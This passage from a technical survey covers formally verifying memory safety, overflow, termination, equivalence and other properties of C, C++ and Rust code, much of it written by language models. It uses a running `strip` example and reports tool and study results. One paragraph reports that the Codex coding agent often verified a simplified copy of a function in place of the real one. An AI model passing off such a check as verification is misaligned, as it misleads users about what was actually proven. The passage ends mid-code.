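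Each check is also local, involving one pointer and one object at one moment, whereas checking that a program sorts correctly means comparing its whole output with its whole input. Amusuo and colleagues use this locality to save time by raising a loop's bound only if the loop can affect a nearby memory access.

An alarm is also easy to confirm, because a single finite run can show that a program is not memory safe. A programmer can compile `strip` with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report memory errors at run time, and pass it nine x's. Without the sanitizer, the extra character might overwrite an unused byte, and the run would look normal.

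However, C supplies only part of the specification. It fixes the size of `out` but does not link the pointer `in` to the number `n`. Whether reading `in[i]` is safe depends on what the caller passes, so the harness has to specify that `in` points to at least `n` characters. If the harness omits this, the tool reports a read error that may never occur in the real program. If the harness assumes that `n` is at most 8, the tool misses the real overflow.

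Proving that no access ever fails also means covering the same paths as for any other property, even if each check along the way is trivial. For the repaired `strip`, the invariant 0 ≤ `j` ≤ 8 avoids that work, but programs that use linked structures need more complicated invariants. This loop frees a linked list:

```c
while (p != NULL) {
    struct node *next = p->next;
    free(p);
    p = next;
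}
```

If the last node points back to an earlier one, the loop returns to memory it has already freed. Proving the loop safe for lists of any length requires an invariant that every node still ahead is live and that no node occurs twice. This invariant covers an unlimited number of objects, while the one for `strip` limits a single number.

Two pointers to the same object add another difficulty, because a write through one changes what the program reads through the other. SeaHorn's Horn-clause method handles this by modelling the heap (memory allocated as the program runs) essentially as an array. *RustHorn* (2020) reports that this approach has trouble scaling but calls it quite effective for automated verification.

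No algorithm can decide memory safety for all programs, since the halting argument from the previous section also works with a null dereference in place of the failing assertion. Mathur and colleagues found a class of programs for which memory safety is decidable, roughly those that make a single pass over lists or trees. Their method takes time proportional to the length of the program but exponential in the number of variables. It needs no hand-written invariants and doesn't simplify the heap's structure, but it excludes arrays and pointer arithmetic, so it can't handle `strip`.

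Memory safety is easy to state but not always easy to prove. Disproving it takes less work, since the tool can stop at the first run that violates it.

### A model guesses and a tool checks

Byrnes and Dodds use language models to supply the missing facts about callers. Their tool, CNnotator, prompts a model to annotate a C function in CN, a language for describing which memory a function may use. For `strip`, the annotation would state that the function needs access to positions 0 to `n` − 1 of `in`. CN then generates 100 inputs that fit the annotation and runs the function on them to check for memory errors. If a test fails, the model gets the error message and can revise the annotation up to six times. CN can also attempt a proof, but Byrnes and Dodds used only the tests, which don't require loop invariants.

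The best model, OpenAI's o3, produced annotations that passed for 30 of 31 functions, 28 of them on the first attempt. GPT-4o reached 71%. Byrnes and Dodds read all of o3's annotations and found them correct for every input, not just the tested ones. Most of the examples were under 50 lines, though, and 17 of the 31 functions came from language models asked for difficult cases.

A wrong annotation can pass if it requires too much. Byrnes and Dodds give the example of an annotation that requires an array twice as long as the function needs. They accept this because the right requirement often depends on how the rest of the program calls the function. But a model could annotate the original `strip` with the requirement that `n` is at most 8. Every test would then pass, and callers would have to prevent the overflow.

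AutoSOUP, by Amusuo and colleagues, also examines the callers. It builds harnesses for CBMC, starting with a bound of 1 for every loop and almost no assumptions about the inputs. A fixed procedure gives a language model small tasks, such as estimating how many iterations a loop needs to overflow a buffer. When CBMC reports an error, the model proposes an assumption that would rule it out, then checks whether the program's real callers satisfy it. For `strip`, it might propose `n` ≤ 8. If it found a caller that can pass a longer text, AutoSOUP would report a vulnerability instead of accepting the assumption.

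The results depend heavily on these assumptions. On average, 413 of 580 checks passed before this last stage, and 532 of 539 passed after it. CBMC produces the proof, but the proof needs assumptions that are supported only by the model's reading of the callers.

Amusuo and colleagues put 60 known vulnerabilities back into three embedded operating systems. AutoSOUP, using GPT-5.3-Codex as its model, exposed 40 of them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, working without AutoSOUP's fixed procedure, exposed 17, and Seeker, an earlier verifier, exposed 25. AutoSOUP produced harnesses that compiled and checked the intended function for 93% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 31.6% for Codex. Codex often failed to compile the real function and verified a simplified copy instead. AutoSOUP also led the researchers to 20 new vulnerabilities, most of them out-of-bounds reads and writes. A harness took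 just over two hours and $3 on average.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, restrict the model further. They treat every dereference, access and free as an obligation, a condition that must be shown to hold, or "discharged". They object that language models treat an obligation as discharged as soon as they can produce a plausible reason. In a Bluetooth function from the Linux kernel, one call can invalidate an object that the next lines still use to release a lock. The model they tested labeled the function safe in all nine runs, on the grounds that releasing a lock doesn't free memory.

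In the LeanGuard system, the model supplies evidence but never discharges a proof obligation. A parser lists the dangerous operations and the protections in the code, such as null checks. The model may propose additions and removals, but LeanGuard rejects additions that don't match the source text and never removes certain high-risk entries. A fixed program then pairs operations with protections. The proof assistant Lean, which accepts only conclusions it can check formally, leaves an obligation open if no protection covers it.

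Zhao and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 801 C and C++ functions, about half of them vulnerable, covering five kinds of weakness. They compared it with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used directly, through Codex, and through Anthropic's agent Claude Code. LeanGuard had the higher F1 score in all 15 comparisons. F1 combines the share of real defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. For double frees under Claude Code, the share of defects found rose from 21% to 42% with LeanGuard, while the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 79%.

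These results are far from proof. LeanGuard's verdicts were right for between 59% and 74% of functions, depending on the weakness and the setup, and always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Lean checks a summary of the function, not the C code itself. For buffer overflows, the pairing can fall back on matching names, so a length check with the right name and the wrong limit could count as protection. A final step can also override Lean's result and mark a function safe while an obligation is still open. Zhao and colleagues argue that larger models won't fix premature discharge, but they tested only one model. They call LeanGuard an exploratory prototype.

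### Python, Java and Rust

Much generated code is in languages that rule out most memory errors. Suppose a model wrote `strip` in one of them with the same eight-place array and missing comparison. On the ninth character, Python would raise an `IndexError`, Java would throw an exception, and Rust would panic, which normally ends the program. The mistake can still crash a service, but it can't overwrite other data. Idiomatic Python would probably avoid it by appending to a list that grows as needed.

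Python and Java prevent use after free by reclaiming an object only when the program can no longer reach it. Rust relies mostly on rules that the compiler enforces, which Priya and Gurfinkel (2024) summarise in *Ownership in low-level intermediate representation*: each value has exactly one owner, a reference can't outlive the owner, and a value can have either one reference that may change it or any number that may only read it. These rules can also speed up verification. When Priya and Gurfinkel added similar ownership information to C programs, SeaBMC could often read a value stored with the pointer instead of searching its model of memory, and solving became 1.3 to 5 times as fast.

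For code written entirely in safe Rust, or in Python or Java without outside libraries, a proof of memory safety adds almost nothing to what the language already guarantees. Checking whether the program can stop unexpectedly is more useful. *HarnessLLM* (2026), which has a language model write harnesses for Kani, therefore checks Rust code for panics as well as memory errors.

Memory safety matters again where the code leaves these protections behind. Rust's `unsafe` keyword permits operations that the compiler can't check, usually for speed or low-level access. This line writes to `out` without a bounds check:

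```rust
unsafe { *out.get_unchecked_mut(j) = c; }
```

When `j` is 8, it has the same overflow as the C version. Tafese and colleagues write that memory safety needs verification beyond the compiler in code that mixes safe and unsafe Rust. SeaBMC and Kani can check such code up to a bound. RustBelt, as described in *RustHorn*, uses hand-built proofs to show that Rust libraries containing unsafe code are safe to use.

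Abdelrazek and Lee (2026), in *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration*, tried KLEE on 31 published snippets of vulnerable Rust code. The snippets were too incomplete to compile, so language models wrote new functions that imitated each kind of bug, for example by freeing a buffer and then writing to it. KLEE reported errors for 26 of the 31. But the models had put the faults into the new functions, so this doesn't show that KLEE would find the bugs in the original code. Only 124 of the 1,206 reported errors were invalid memory accesses. The rest came from calls that KLEE couldn't model, some of them caused by the generated wrappers.

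The same problem arises when Python or Java code calls a library written in C. If a Python program passes a nine-letter word to a compiled copy of the original `strip`, the C code overflows and Python's checks never run. Verifying the Python code alone would miss this, so the tool has to analyse the C function, with a harness that allows every text and length the Python program could pass.

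## Other properties, from overflow to full correctness

The repaired `strip` never writes outside `out`, whatever text it receives. Given nine letters, it copies the first eight, silently drops the last one and returns 8. It still passes a memory-safety check because every access is valid. To catch the dropped letter, somebody has to write down a different property, "all non-space characters are copied".

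Four questions explain most of what makes one property harder to check than another:

| Property | Who writes the specification? | Can one finite run refute it? | Runs compared | Invariant needed for loops of any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overflow or other undefined behaviour | The C standard | Yes | 1 | Usually limits on single numbers |
| Assertion | The programmer | Yes | 1 | Depends on the assertion |
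| No data race | The C standard | Yes, with the order of the threads' steps | 1 | Which thread may use which memory, and when |
| Termination | Nobody, it is the same for every program | No | 1 | A quantity that shrinks in every round |
| Equivalence to an older program | Nobody, the older program serves | No, but one input can | 2, one of each program | A relation between the two programs' variables |
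| No secret reaches the output | Someone who marks the secrets and outputs | No, it takes a pair of runs | 2 of the same program | A relation between the two copies |
| Full functional correctness | Someone who knows what the program is for | Yes for a wrong result, no for a missing one | Usually 1 | Often a statement about whole arrays or lists |

### Overflow and assertions

A tool detects signed integer overflow as it does memory errors, by adding its own checks, in this case before every addition, subtraction and multiplication. Signed overflow, like division by zero, is undefined behaviour, meaning that the standard places no requirements on the program after it occurs. The result can be worse than a wrong number, because a compiler may assume that signed overflow never happens and delete a test such as `if (x + 1 < x)`, which the programmer wrote to detect it. Unsigned numbers wrap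 around by definition, and hash functions rely on this, so an alarm about unsigned overflow may be unwanted.

In `strip`, the main addition to check is `i++`. If `n` is −1, the test `i != n` stays true while `i` climbs to 2,147,483,647, and the next increment overflows. A real run would read past the end of `in` long before that. If the harness requires `n` to be at least 0, the invariant `i` ≤ `n` rules out this overflow. The loop body runs only when `i` differs from `n`, so `i` is below `n` and can safely grow by one.

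The programmer supplies the condition for an assertion. A verifier turns `assert(c)` into `if (!c) error();` and checks whether any run can reach the call to `error`, so researchers call this a reachability property. Assertions can also check the order of events if the programmer adds extra variables. To check that a program never reads a file after closing it, a programmer can set a flag when the program closes the file and assert before each read that the flag is not set.

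### Termination

Overflow and failed assertions violate safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A violation occurs at a definite step, and the run up to that step is the counterexample. Termination is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run refutes termination, because a run that has not ended might still end at the next step.

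Bayer and colleagues give an example that reduces to this loop, where `x` is an unsigned 32-bit input:

```c
while (x != 0)
    x = x - 2;
```

An even `x` reaches 0, but an odd `x` reaches 1, wraps around to 4,294,967,295 and continues through the odd numbers forever. A tester who tries `x` = 1 sees only a program that hasn't finished yet. A tool can show that it never will by using the statement "`x` is odd", which is true at the start, stays true after every round and rules out 0. Here an invariant refutes the property instead of proving it. Mistral Large 3, one of the language models that Bayer and colleagues tested, mentioned the wraparound but wrote that the sequence must still reach 0.

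To prove termination, a tool looks for a ranking function, a quantity that falls in every round but can't fall forever. For `strip` with `n` ≥ 0, this is `n` − `i`, which drops by one per round until the loop stops at 0. Path-by-path execution is poorly suited to this search, since a path still running at the time limit could be slow or endless. A programmer who cares only about speed can check an easier property, such as "the loop ends within a million rounds". This is a safety property, so one finite run can refute it.

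### Data races

A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location at the same time, at least one of them writes, and nothing coordinates them. Suppose a programmer declares `out` as `static`, so its contents survive after `strip` returns. All calls then share one array, and two threads that call `strip` at once both write to `out[0]`. With the original local array, each call has its own copy, so this race can't occur.

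One finite run is enough to show a race, but the counterexample has to include the order in which the threads took their steps. The number of possible orders grows much like the number of paths. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and every branch inside a thread multiplies the combinations to check.

ESBMC limits this growth by bounding the number of context switches, the points where one thread stops and another continues. Only 20 of the 184,756 orders have two switches or fewer. According to Dantas and colleagues, this bound makes the search for races and deadlocks finite. As with a loop bound, a pass doesn't cover runs with more switches.

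### Information flow

Suppose the text given to `strip` is a password and the program writes the returned count to a public log. The property "no secret reaches the output" means that changing the secret never changes what the log shows. If p is the public input and s and t are any two secrets, then

f(p, s) = f(p, t).

Detecting a violation of this property requires comparing at least two runs. A result of 2 for the text "ab" is harmless if every two-character text gives 2, but "a" followed by a space gives 1, and that difference reveals the leak. Researchers call properties that compare several runs hyperproperties.

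A tool for single runs can still check this one if the harness runs two copies of the program together:

```c
int r1 = strip(a, n);
int r2 = strip(b, n);
assert(r1 == r2);
```

The texts `a` and `b` are separate unknowns, while both calls share the public length `n`. The comparison is an ordinary assertion, but every path of the first call combines with every path of the second. For ten characters, 1,024 paths become 1,048,576 pairs. Stepping through both loops together can avoid some of this work when the two calls behave alike.

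Specifying the property also takes judgement, because useful programs often have to reveal something. A login check tells the user whether the password was right, so it would violate a strict ban on information flow. Someone has to state which leaks are acceptable. The assertion above also covers only the returned value, so it would miss a leak through the program's running time.

### The missing ninth character

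Full functional correctness means that the program does everything it is supposed to do. For the repaired `strip`, a programmer could put this check just before `return j`:

```c
int k, m = 0;
for (k = 0; k != n; k++)
    if (in[k] != ' ') {
        assert(m < j && out[m] == in[k]);
        m++;
    }
assert(m == j);
```

The counter `m` is the position where the next non-space character should be. The assertion inside the loop requires each non-space character to be in `out`, in the original order. The last assertion requires that the function kept nothing else. For nine x's, `m` and `j` are both 8 at the ninth character, so `m < j` fails.

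This is the same path that overflowed in the original function, so the repair replaced a memory error with a wrong result. The checking loop adds no paths, because every character it tests has already caused a fork in the main loop.

After seeing the counterexample, the programmer must decide whether `strip` should return an error code, use a larger array, or keep only the first eight characters as documented behavior. A memory-safety check alone would not have revealed the need for this decision. If the prompt asked only for "a function that removes spaces", it doesn't specify which behavior is correct.

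Proving the assertion for texts of any length also requires a stronger invariant. Suppose the harness allows any number of spaces but at most eight other characters. For memory safety, the invariant 0 ≤ `j` ≤ 8 was enough. For the assertion, the invariant must be that after `i` rounds, the first `j` places of `out` hold exactly the non-space characters among the first `i` characters of `in`, in order. An invariant about the contents of two arrays is much harder for a solver to discover than a limit on one number.

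Full correctness also requires termination, which even this assertion does not check. The assertion comes after the main loop, so a version of `strip` that never left the loop would never fail it.

### How many tasks the tools solve

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) offers the broadest evidence on how these properties compare in practice. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 36,402 C tasks. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. There are six properties, none of which requires comparing two runs: the program never reaches an error function, is memory safe, frees all memory before it ends, has no signed overflow, has no data race, and terminates.

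A tool has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. It earns two points for a correct proof and one for correctly reporting a violation, and loses 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. The table gives the winner in each category and compares its score with that of Symbiotic, the most successful tool built mainly on symbolic execution.

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Tasks the winner solved | Winner's share of possible points | Symbiotic's share |
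|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 55% | 46% |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 73% | 73% |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 82% | under 1% |
| Overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 83% | 64% |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 90% | 38% |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 38% | 37% |

The concurrency category includes data races and other properties of programs with several threads. "Software systems" contains code from real software, with various properties.

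Symbiotic was better at finding errors than at proving their absence, as one would expect from a search through paths. It found 62% of the violations but proved only 36% of the correct programs correct. UAutomizer, the overall winner, found 41% and proved 48%. In Test-Comp (2026), a sister competition for test generators, Symbiotic also came second at producing tests that reach a known error, with 1,151 of 1,895 points to the 1,486 of the winner, FuSeBMC.

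Neither KLEE nor SeaHorn competed in 2026. The organisers ran CBMC without support from an active team, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well the current version performs.

The high percentages for memory safety and overflow depend heavily on the choice of programs. In the detailed results of SV-COMP (2026), 79% of the memory-safety tasks and 76% of the overflow tasks come from Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs that each demonstrate a known type of weakness. CPAchecker earned every possible point on the Juliet memory-safety tasks. The scoring gives each subcategory equal weight, so Symbiotic earned only 73% of the points although it solved 92% of the tasks.

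The same properties were much harder to check on real programs. On Coreutils, the command-line tools that KLEE became known for testing, the best scores were 4 points out of 58 for overflow and 26 out of 231 for memory safety. On 836 tasks from an Intel security module, CPAchecker led with 71 points out of 1,014, and Symbiotic scored zero.

Checking generated code would also require someone to write each property and mark the unknown inputs, which is already done for the competition's tasks. The tasks are public, and during a training phase the teams can see their results, fix their tools and submit them again.

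Other rules put the tools at a disadvantage. The fifteen-minute limit is short compared with the hour per program that KLEE had in 2008. Almost half of the reachability tasks (6,789) belong to a subcategory where the property always holds, so being good at finding bugs earns no points there. Symbiotic got 17% of the points in that subcategory and CPAchecker got 64%. For many tasks, a tool must also supply a witness, a file that justifies its answer, and a separate program must confirm the witness. ESBMC gave the right answer on another 2,456 reachability tasks but got no points for them because no program confirmed its witnesses. If those answers had counted, ESBMC would have had more correct answers than CPAchecker.

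Language models have different weak points. Using tasks from the 2025 competition, Bayer and colleagues found that memory-safety violations were the hardest for models to detect; Claude Opus 4.7 missed 14% of them. The 14 models each detected between 30% and 100% of overflows and between 37% and 97% of data races. Each of these figures is based on only 50 programs with a violation.

### When the old program is the specification

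Equivalence checking is especially well suited to a common use of language models, rewriting existing programs. When a model translates a C program into Rust, or rewrites it to run faster, the new program should do what the old one did, so the old program serves as a specification far more precise than a prompt.

Suppose a model speeds up the original `strip` by removing the branch, as in the section on path explosion. The new version writes every character to `out[j]` but increases `j` only after a non-space. Given eight letters followed by a space, the old function skips the space, while the new one writes it to `out[8]`, past the end of the array. Both return 8, so the checker has to compare memory errors as well as results.

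A proof of equivalence can also be simpler than a proof of correctness. If `out` were large enough, the invariant for the two versions would be that `i`, `j` and the first `j` places of `out` are the same in both. We can write this invariant without specifying what the function is for. This works because the two loops advance together. If a model replaced one sorting algorithm with a very different one, the intermediate states would no longer match, and the proof would probably have to show that both programs sort.

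The method also preserves mistakes in the original code. For example, the repaired `strip` drops the ninth letter, and a Rust translation that does the same passes the check.

Undefined behaviour complicates the comparison. Given nine letters, the original C `strip` overflows, while a Rust translation would normally panic. A check for strict equality would count this difference as a translation error. Researchers therefore often check refinement, which requires only that the original program allows everything the translation does. The C standard allows any behaviour after an overflow, so a panic satisfies refinement.

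*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses KLEE for such comparisons. It runs a C function and its Rust translation on symbolic arguments, then compares the formulas for the results. Bai and Palit had four models translate five small C codebases with 176 functions. GPT-4o did best. It produced 158 translations that compiled, and 72% of the output values in those had matching formulas.

The comparison exposed 20 faulty translations, not counting simple failures such as empty functions. In one, the C function decodes a character and, if the encoding is invalid, hands back the first byte of the text. The Rust version left out the line that restores this byte, so for the bytes C2 and 41 (in hexadecimal) it handed back 02 instead of C2. The library's own tests missed this because they checked only the error code. Another fault arose because a C `switch` statement continues into the next case unless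 the programmer stops it, but Rust's `match` does not.

RustAssure can report a mismatch where there is no bug, because it measures how much the formulas differ in form and doesn't use a solver to check whether they are equal. It could treat x + x and 2x as different, for example. On the two codebases that Bai and Palit checked by hand, 86% and 88% of the alarms were correct. The tool can't fully prove a match either, because KLEE had a three-hour time limit, replaced calls to other functions with unknown results, and left up to 28% of the Rust instructions in a codebase unexecuted.

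A newer study removes the bounds. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, had OpenAI's gpt-6-sol translate 519 short C programs, averaging 13 lines. Their tool, R2C2, compiles both versions to LLVM's intermediate code. An AI agent then writes a proof of refinement, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it. They ran two earlier tools on the same translations:

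| Tool | Method | No difference found | Difference reported | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | Proof for runs of any length | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | Random tests, then bounded model checking | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | KLEE on both versions | 147 | 74 | 298 |

Only three of the 519 translations were wrong, and neither earlier tool produced a valid counterexample for any of them. In one, the C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit `int`. For a text of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the C program processes three characters and stops. The Rust version continues through the whole text and panics. VERT unrolls loops at most 14 times, far too few to expose this difference. The other two translations differ from the C programs only when the computer runs out of memory, in which case the C program gets a null pointer and the Rust program panics. Kim and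 colleagues note that a user might accept that difference.

VERT also reported differences for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and all of these were false alarms. In 65 cases, VERT supplied invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. In 32, it required strict equality where refinement would have been enough. The remaining 23 came from changes VERT made to the programs before checking them.

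R2C2 also raised false alarms, which made up 23 of its 26 alarms. They arose because the compiler had given undefined behaviour in the C source a definite meaning. For example, adding 1 to the largest `int` is undefined in C, but in the compiled code the number wraps around. R2C2 then required the Rust version to reproduce the wrapped result. Kim and colleagues also had to decide by hand which inputs each program should accept, so the C program did not supply quite the whole specification.

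The same approach works for optimisation within one language. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, which checks the changes a compiler makes to a program. A language model fills the gaps in a prepared proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks the result. This lets Trivet handle loops and long instruction sequences that are difficult for bounded checks with an SMT solver.

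On average, R2C2 took 23 minutes and $2.91 per translation. The most expensive, a program with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. Kim and colleagues also tried R2C2 on a real image-compression library of 312 lines. It proved the translations of the library's reading and writing functions correct, in 12.6 and 7 hours respectively.

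## What these tools found in LLM-written programs

R2C2 could check each Rust translation against a C original, but most generated programs have no older version to use as a specification. Researchers who check thousands of these programs therefore rely on properties that come with the language, mainly memory safety and the absence of integer overflow. The largest studies all used ESBMC, which can run on a C file without a harness, and they report violations in more than half of the programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict. These figures depend heavily on ESBMC's settings and on the inputs it assumes a program can receive.

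### FormAI and FormAI-v2

In *The FormAI Dataset*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo write 112,000 C programs for about $200. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "relaxed", and asked for at least 50 lines. The researchers kept only programs that compiled, then ran ESBMC with a loop bound of 1 and a limit of 30 seconds per program. ESBMC processed 106,139 programs and reported a violation in 57,389 of them (54%).

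The paper gives only a combined total for passes and undecided programs, 48,749. A separate count of passes would still have been weak evidence of correctness, because one iteration of each loop is not enough to reach even the overflow in `strip`.

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, extended the work to nine models and about 331,000 programs, of which 310,531 remained after they removed near-duplicates. They replaced the fixed bound with k-induction and gave ESBMC 500 seconds per program on a machine with 192 processors. The table shows the results for five of the models, and its last column leaves out timeouts and errors.

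| Model | Violation | Timeout | Pass | Violations among decided programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 67.0% | 16.3% | 11.6% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% | 26.1% | 7.3% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 36.8% | 4.2% | 93% |
| Code Llama 13B | 52.7% | 29.5% | 15.5% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.3% | 31.8% | 12.4% | 81% |
| All nine models | 62.1% | 27.0% | 8.3% | 88% |

The undecided programs make it impossible to rank the models. Of the nine models, GPT-4o-mini has the third-lowest share of programs with violations when all programs are counted, but the highest when only decided programs are counted. It wrote the longest programs, averaging 104 lines, and ESBMC timed out on more than a third of them. Tihanyi and colleagues also conclude that no model is clearly the best.

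Before the main run, ESBMC was tested with different settings on a random sample of 1,000 programs. With 1,000 seconds per program, it flagged 428 programs at a loop bound of 1, 407 at a bound of 2 and 390 at a bound of 3. A higher bound covers more executions but makes the formula larger, and timeouts rose from 21 to 70 and then 94. With a bound of 10 and only one second per program, ESBMC flagged 79 programs and left 684 undecided.

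The sample also raises a doubt about the main result. With the final settings, ESBMC passed 41.6% of the 1,000 sampled programs and flagged 51.9%, but in the full set it passed 8% and flagged 62%. Chance can't explain such a large difference in a random sample, so the two runs or the two sets of programs must have differed in some other way.

### What ESBMC counted as a vulnerability

ESBMC reported 765,366 violations in FormAI-v2, and two types made up about two-thirds of them. Null dereferences were the most common, at 38%. ESBMC can report one when a program calls `malloc` to request memory and uses the result without checking whether the call failed. This is a real fault, but small requests rarely fail on an ordinary computer.

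Another 28% were buffer overflows in `scanf`, a C function that reads typed input. If a program reads a word into an eight-character array with `scanf("%s", out)`, a long word overflows the array. But Tihanyi and colleagues also report two such overflows in a GPT-4 program that adds two numbers. When they asked for a secure version, GPT-4 read the input with `scanf("%d", &number1)` and checked that it was a number. They count both overflows as still present. This call stores one `int` in a variable with room for one `int`, so it can't write past the end. C leaves the behaviour undefined if the user types a number too large for an `int`, so the code does have a fault, but it isn't a buffer overflow. The published totals don't separate cases like this from real overflows.

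The 2023 paper claims that ESBMC's method rules out false positives and that a reported violation is "100% certain". That holds only if ESBMC has no bugs and models the program correctly. The generated programs exposed seven bugs in ESBMC during the first study. The second paper reports 17, of which the developers had fixed 13. They included faults in the overflow checks for unsigned numbers, in the translation of C code and in k-induction, where a mistake could make ESBMC wrongly pass a program. The programs also exposed bugs in CBMC. Lucas Cordeiro, whom Dantas and colleagues name as ESBMC's founding and lead developer, co-wrote both FormAI papers.

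Neither study ran ESBMC on human solutions to the same tasks. The 2024 paper found similar patterns in how often generated and human code use C keywords such as `if` and `return`, but this doesn't show which code has more faults.

### Generated and human solutions to the same tasks

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, made the missing comparison with human-written code, using a dataset called VulBench-CPP. They took 851 tasks from CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems, and asked each of three models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) for three C++ solutions per task. The dataset has 7,223 generated programs and 1,695 human-written ones, with no more than two of the latter per task.

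The researchers ran each program's public tests, then ran them again with sanitizers. They also used two static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code. They ran ESBMC with a loop bound of 10, a limit of 60 seconds and unwinding assertions off, so a pass covers only ten rounds of each loop.

At first ESBMC couldn't parse 5,039 of the 8,918 programs, including 90% of the human ones. Most of the failures came from a single line, `#include <bits/stdc++.h>`, which loads the whole standard library at once. It conflicts with ESBMC's own models of that library. The line appears in 84% of the human programs and in none of Gemma's. The researchers replaced it and made two other edits that don't change what the programs do. ESBMC then gave these verdicts:

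| Verdict | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2,058 | 23.1% |
| Pass | 1,501 | 16.8% |
| Timeout | 3,036 | 34.0% |
| Parse error | 2,315 | 26.0% |
| Other error | 8 | 0.1% |

Even after the edits, ESBMC decided only 40% of the programs. The sanitizers and ESBMC also gave different pictures of generated and human code:

| Source | Sanitizer errors, among compiled programs | Programs ESBMC decided | ESBMC violations, among decided programs |
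|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 8.6% | 33.3% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.6% | 38.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 9.8% | 34.1% | 64.7% |
| Human | 2.6% | 58.9% | 60.1% |

The sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled, 3.6 times the rate for human-written programs. Signed integer overflow affected 5.05% of generated programs and 0.66% of human-written ones, and heap overflows affected 2.39% and 0.24%. Out-of-bounds reads were the exception, occurring less often in generated code (0.78%) than in human-written code (1.20%).

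Solutions to the same task tend to share its difficulties, so Mahmud and colleagues also used a statistical model that groups programs by task to compare the sources. The model gives an odds ratio. The odds are the number of flagged programs divided by the number of unflagged ones, and a ratio above 1 means the odds are higher for generated code. The ratio was 2.15 for the sanitizers, after adjusting for the share of tests each program passed. It was 0.75 for ESBMC, so generated code had lower odds of a violation.

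The ESBMC comparison is weak because the tool decided a far larger share of the human programs than of the generated ones. It found violations in 20% of the generated programs and passed 15%. If it could decide the rest with the same settings, the share with violations could be anywhere from 20% to 85%. The range for human programs is 35% to 77%, which lies inside the range for generated ones. Mahmud and colleagues call the comparison descriptive for the same reason.

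The sanitizer comparison has better coverage but is uneven, because the competitions had already accepted the human solutions, while the models answered once and couldn't run their code. Only 19% of the generated programs passed all their tests, against 75% of the human ones. The order was reversed among programs that passed every test, where the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 generated programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human ones (3.6%).

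Mahmud and colleagues caution that the generated programs in this group are a small selection. These programs may well come from easier tasks. Still, developers usually throw away or repair code that fails its tests, so the figures for passing programs may better reflect the code that ends up in use.

Human code didn't do better with the static analysers either. One of them, cppcheck, flagged 45% of human programs and 34–46% of generated programs, depending on the model, mostly for code quality. Longer programs received more warnings, and once the researchers adjusted for length, generated code had lower odds of a warning than human code.

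For 100 of the tasks, the researchers also added two clean human solutions to the prompt as examples. The share of programs with sanitizer errors fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, but the second group had only 20 errors, so the drop could be due to chance.

All three models are open-weight and were released in 2024 or early 2025, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about frontier models. ESBMC reported violations in 60% of the human programs it decided, which affects how to read the FormAI figures. As Mahmud and colleagues point out, a similar rate in generated code is little evidence of risks specific to AI.

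### Why ESBMC and the sanitizers disagree

Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were in both groups. Mahmud and colleagues measure the overlap by dividing the number of programs that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged:

120 / (657 + 1,280 − 120) ≈ 0.07.

Their counts give the full breakdown:

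| | ESBMC violation | ESBMC pass | ESBMC undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer error | 120 | 99 | 438 |
| No sanitizer error | 1,160 | 783 | 2,362 |

Among the programs it decided, ESBMC flagged 120 of the 219 that failed in testing (55%, first row) and 1,160 of the 1,943 that did not (60%, second row). An ESBMC alarm therefore did not indicate that a program's tests would trigger an error.

Much of the disagreement comes from programs that ESBMC couldn't decide. It reached no verdict on 438 of the 657 programs with a sanitizer error, mostly because it timed out. Better parsing and more time would help with these, but not with the 99 programs that ESBMC passed.

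Gemma's solution to a task called "Divisor Subtraction" is one of the 99. The program repeatedly subtracts from n its smallest divisor above 1 and counts the steps in an `int`:

```cpp
while (n != 0) {
    /* set d to the smallest divisor of n above 1 */
    n -= d;
    count++;
}
```

Each round subtracts 2 from an even n, so if n is ten billion, the loop runs five billion times and `count` overflows before it ends. The sanitizer caught this in three of the eight tests. ESBMC checked ten rounds and reported a pass. No practical loop bound would reach this overflow, but an unwinding assertion would have shown that the check was incomplete.

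The 1,160 programs that only ESBMC flagged have a different main explanation. ESBMC lets the input take any value, while a competition task limits it. Integer overflow accounts for 1,261 of all 2,058 violations, and many of the counterexamples use numbers that the task rules out. Mahmud and colleagues give an example from another Gemma solution, shortened here:

```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
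/* read n numbers into x */
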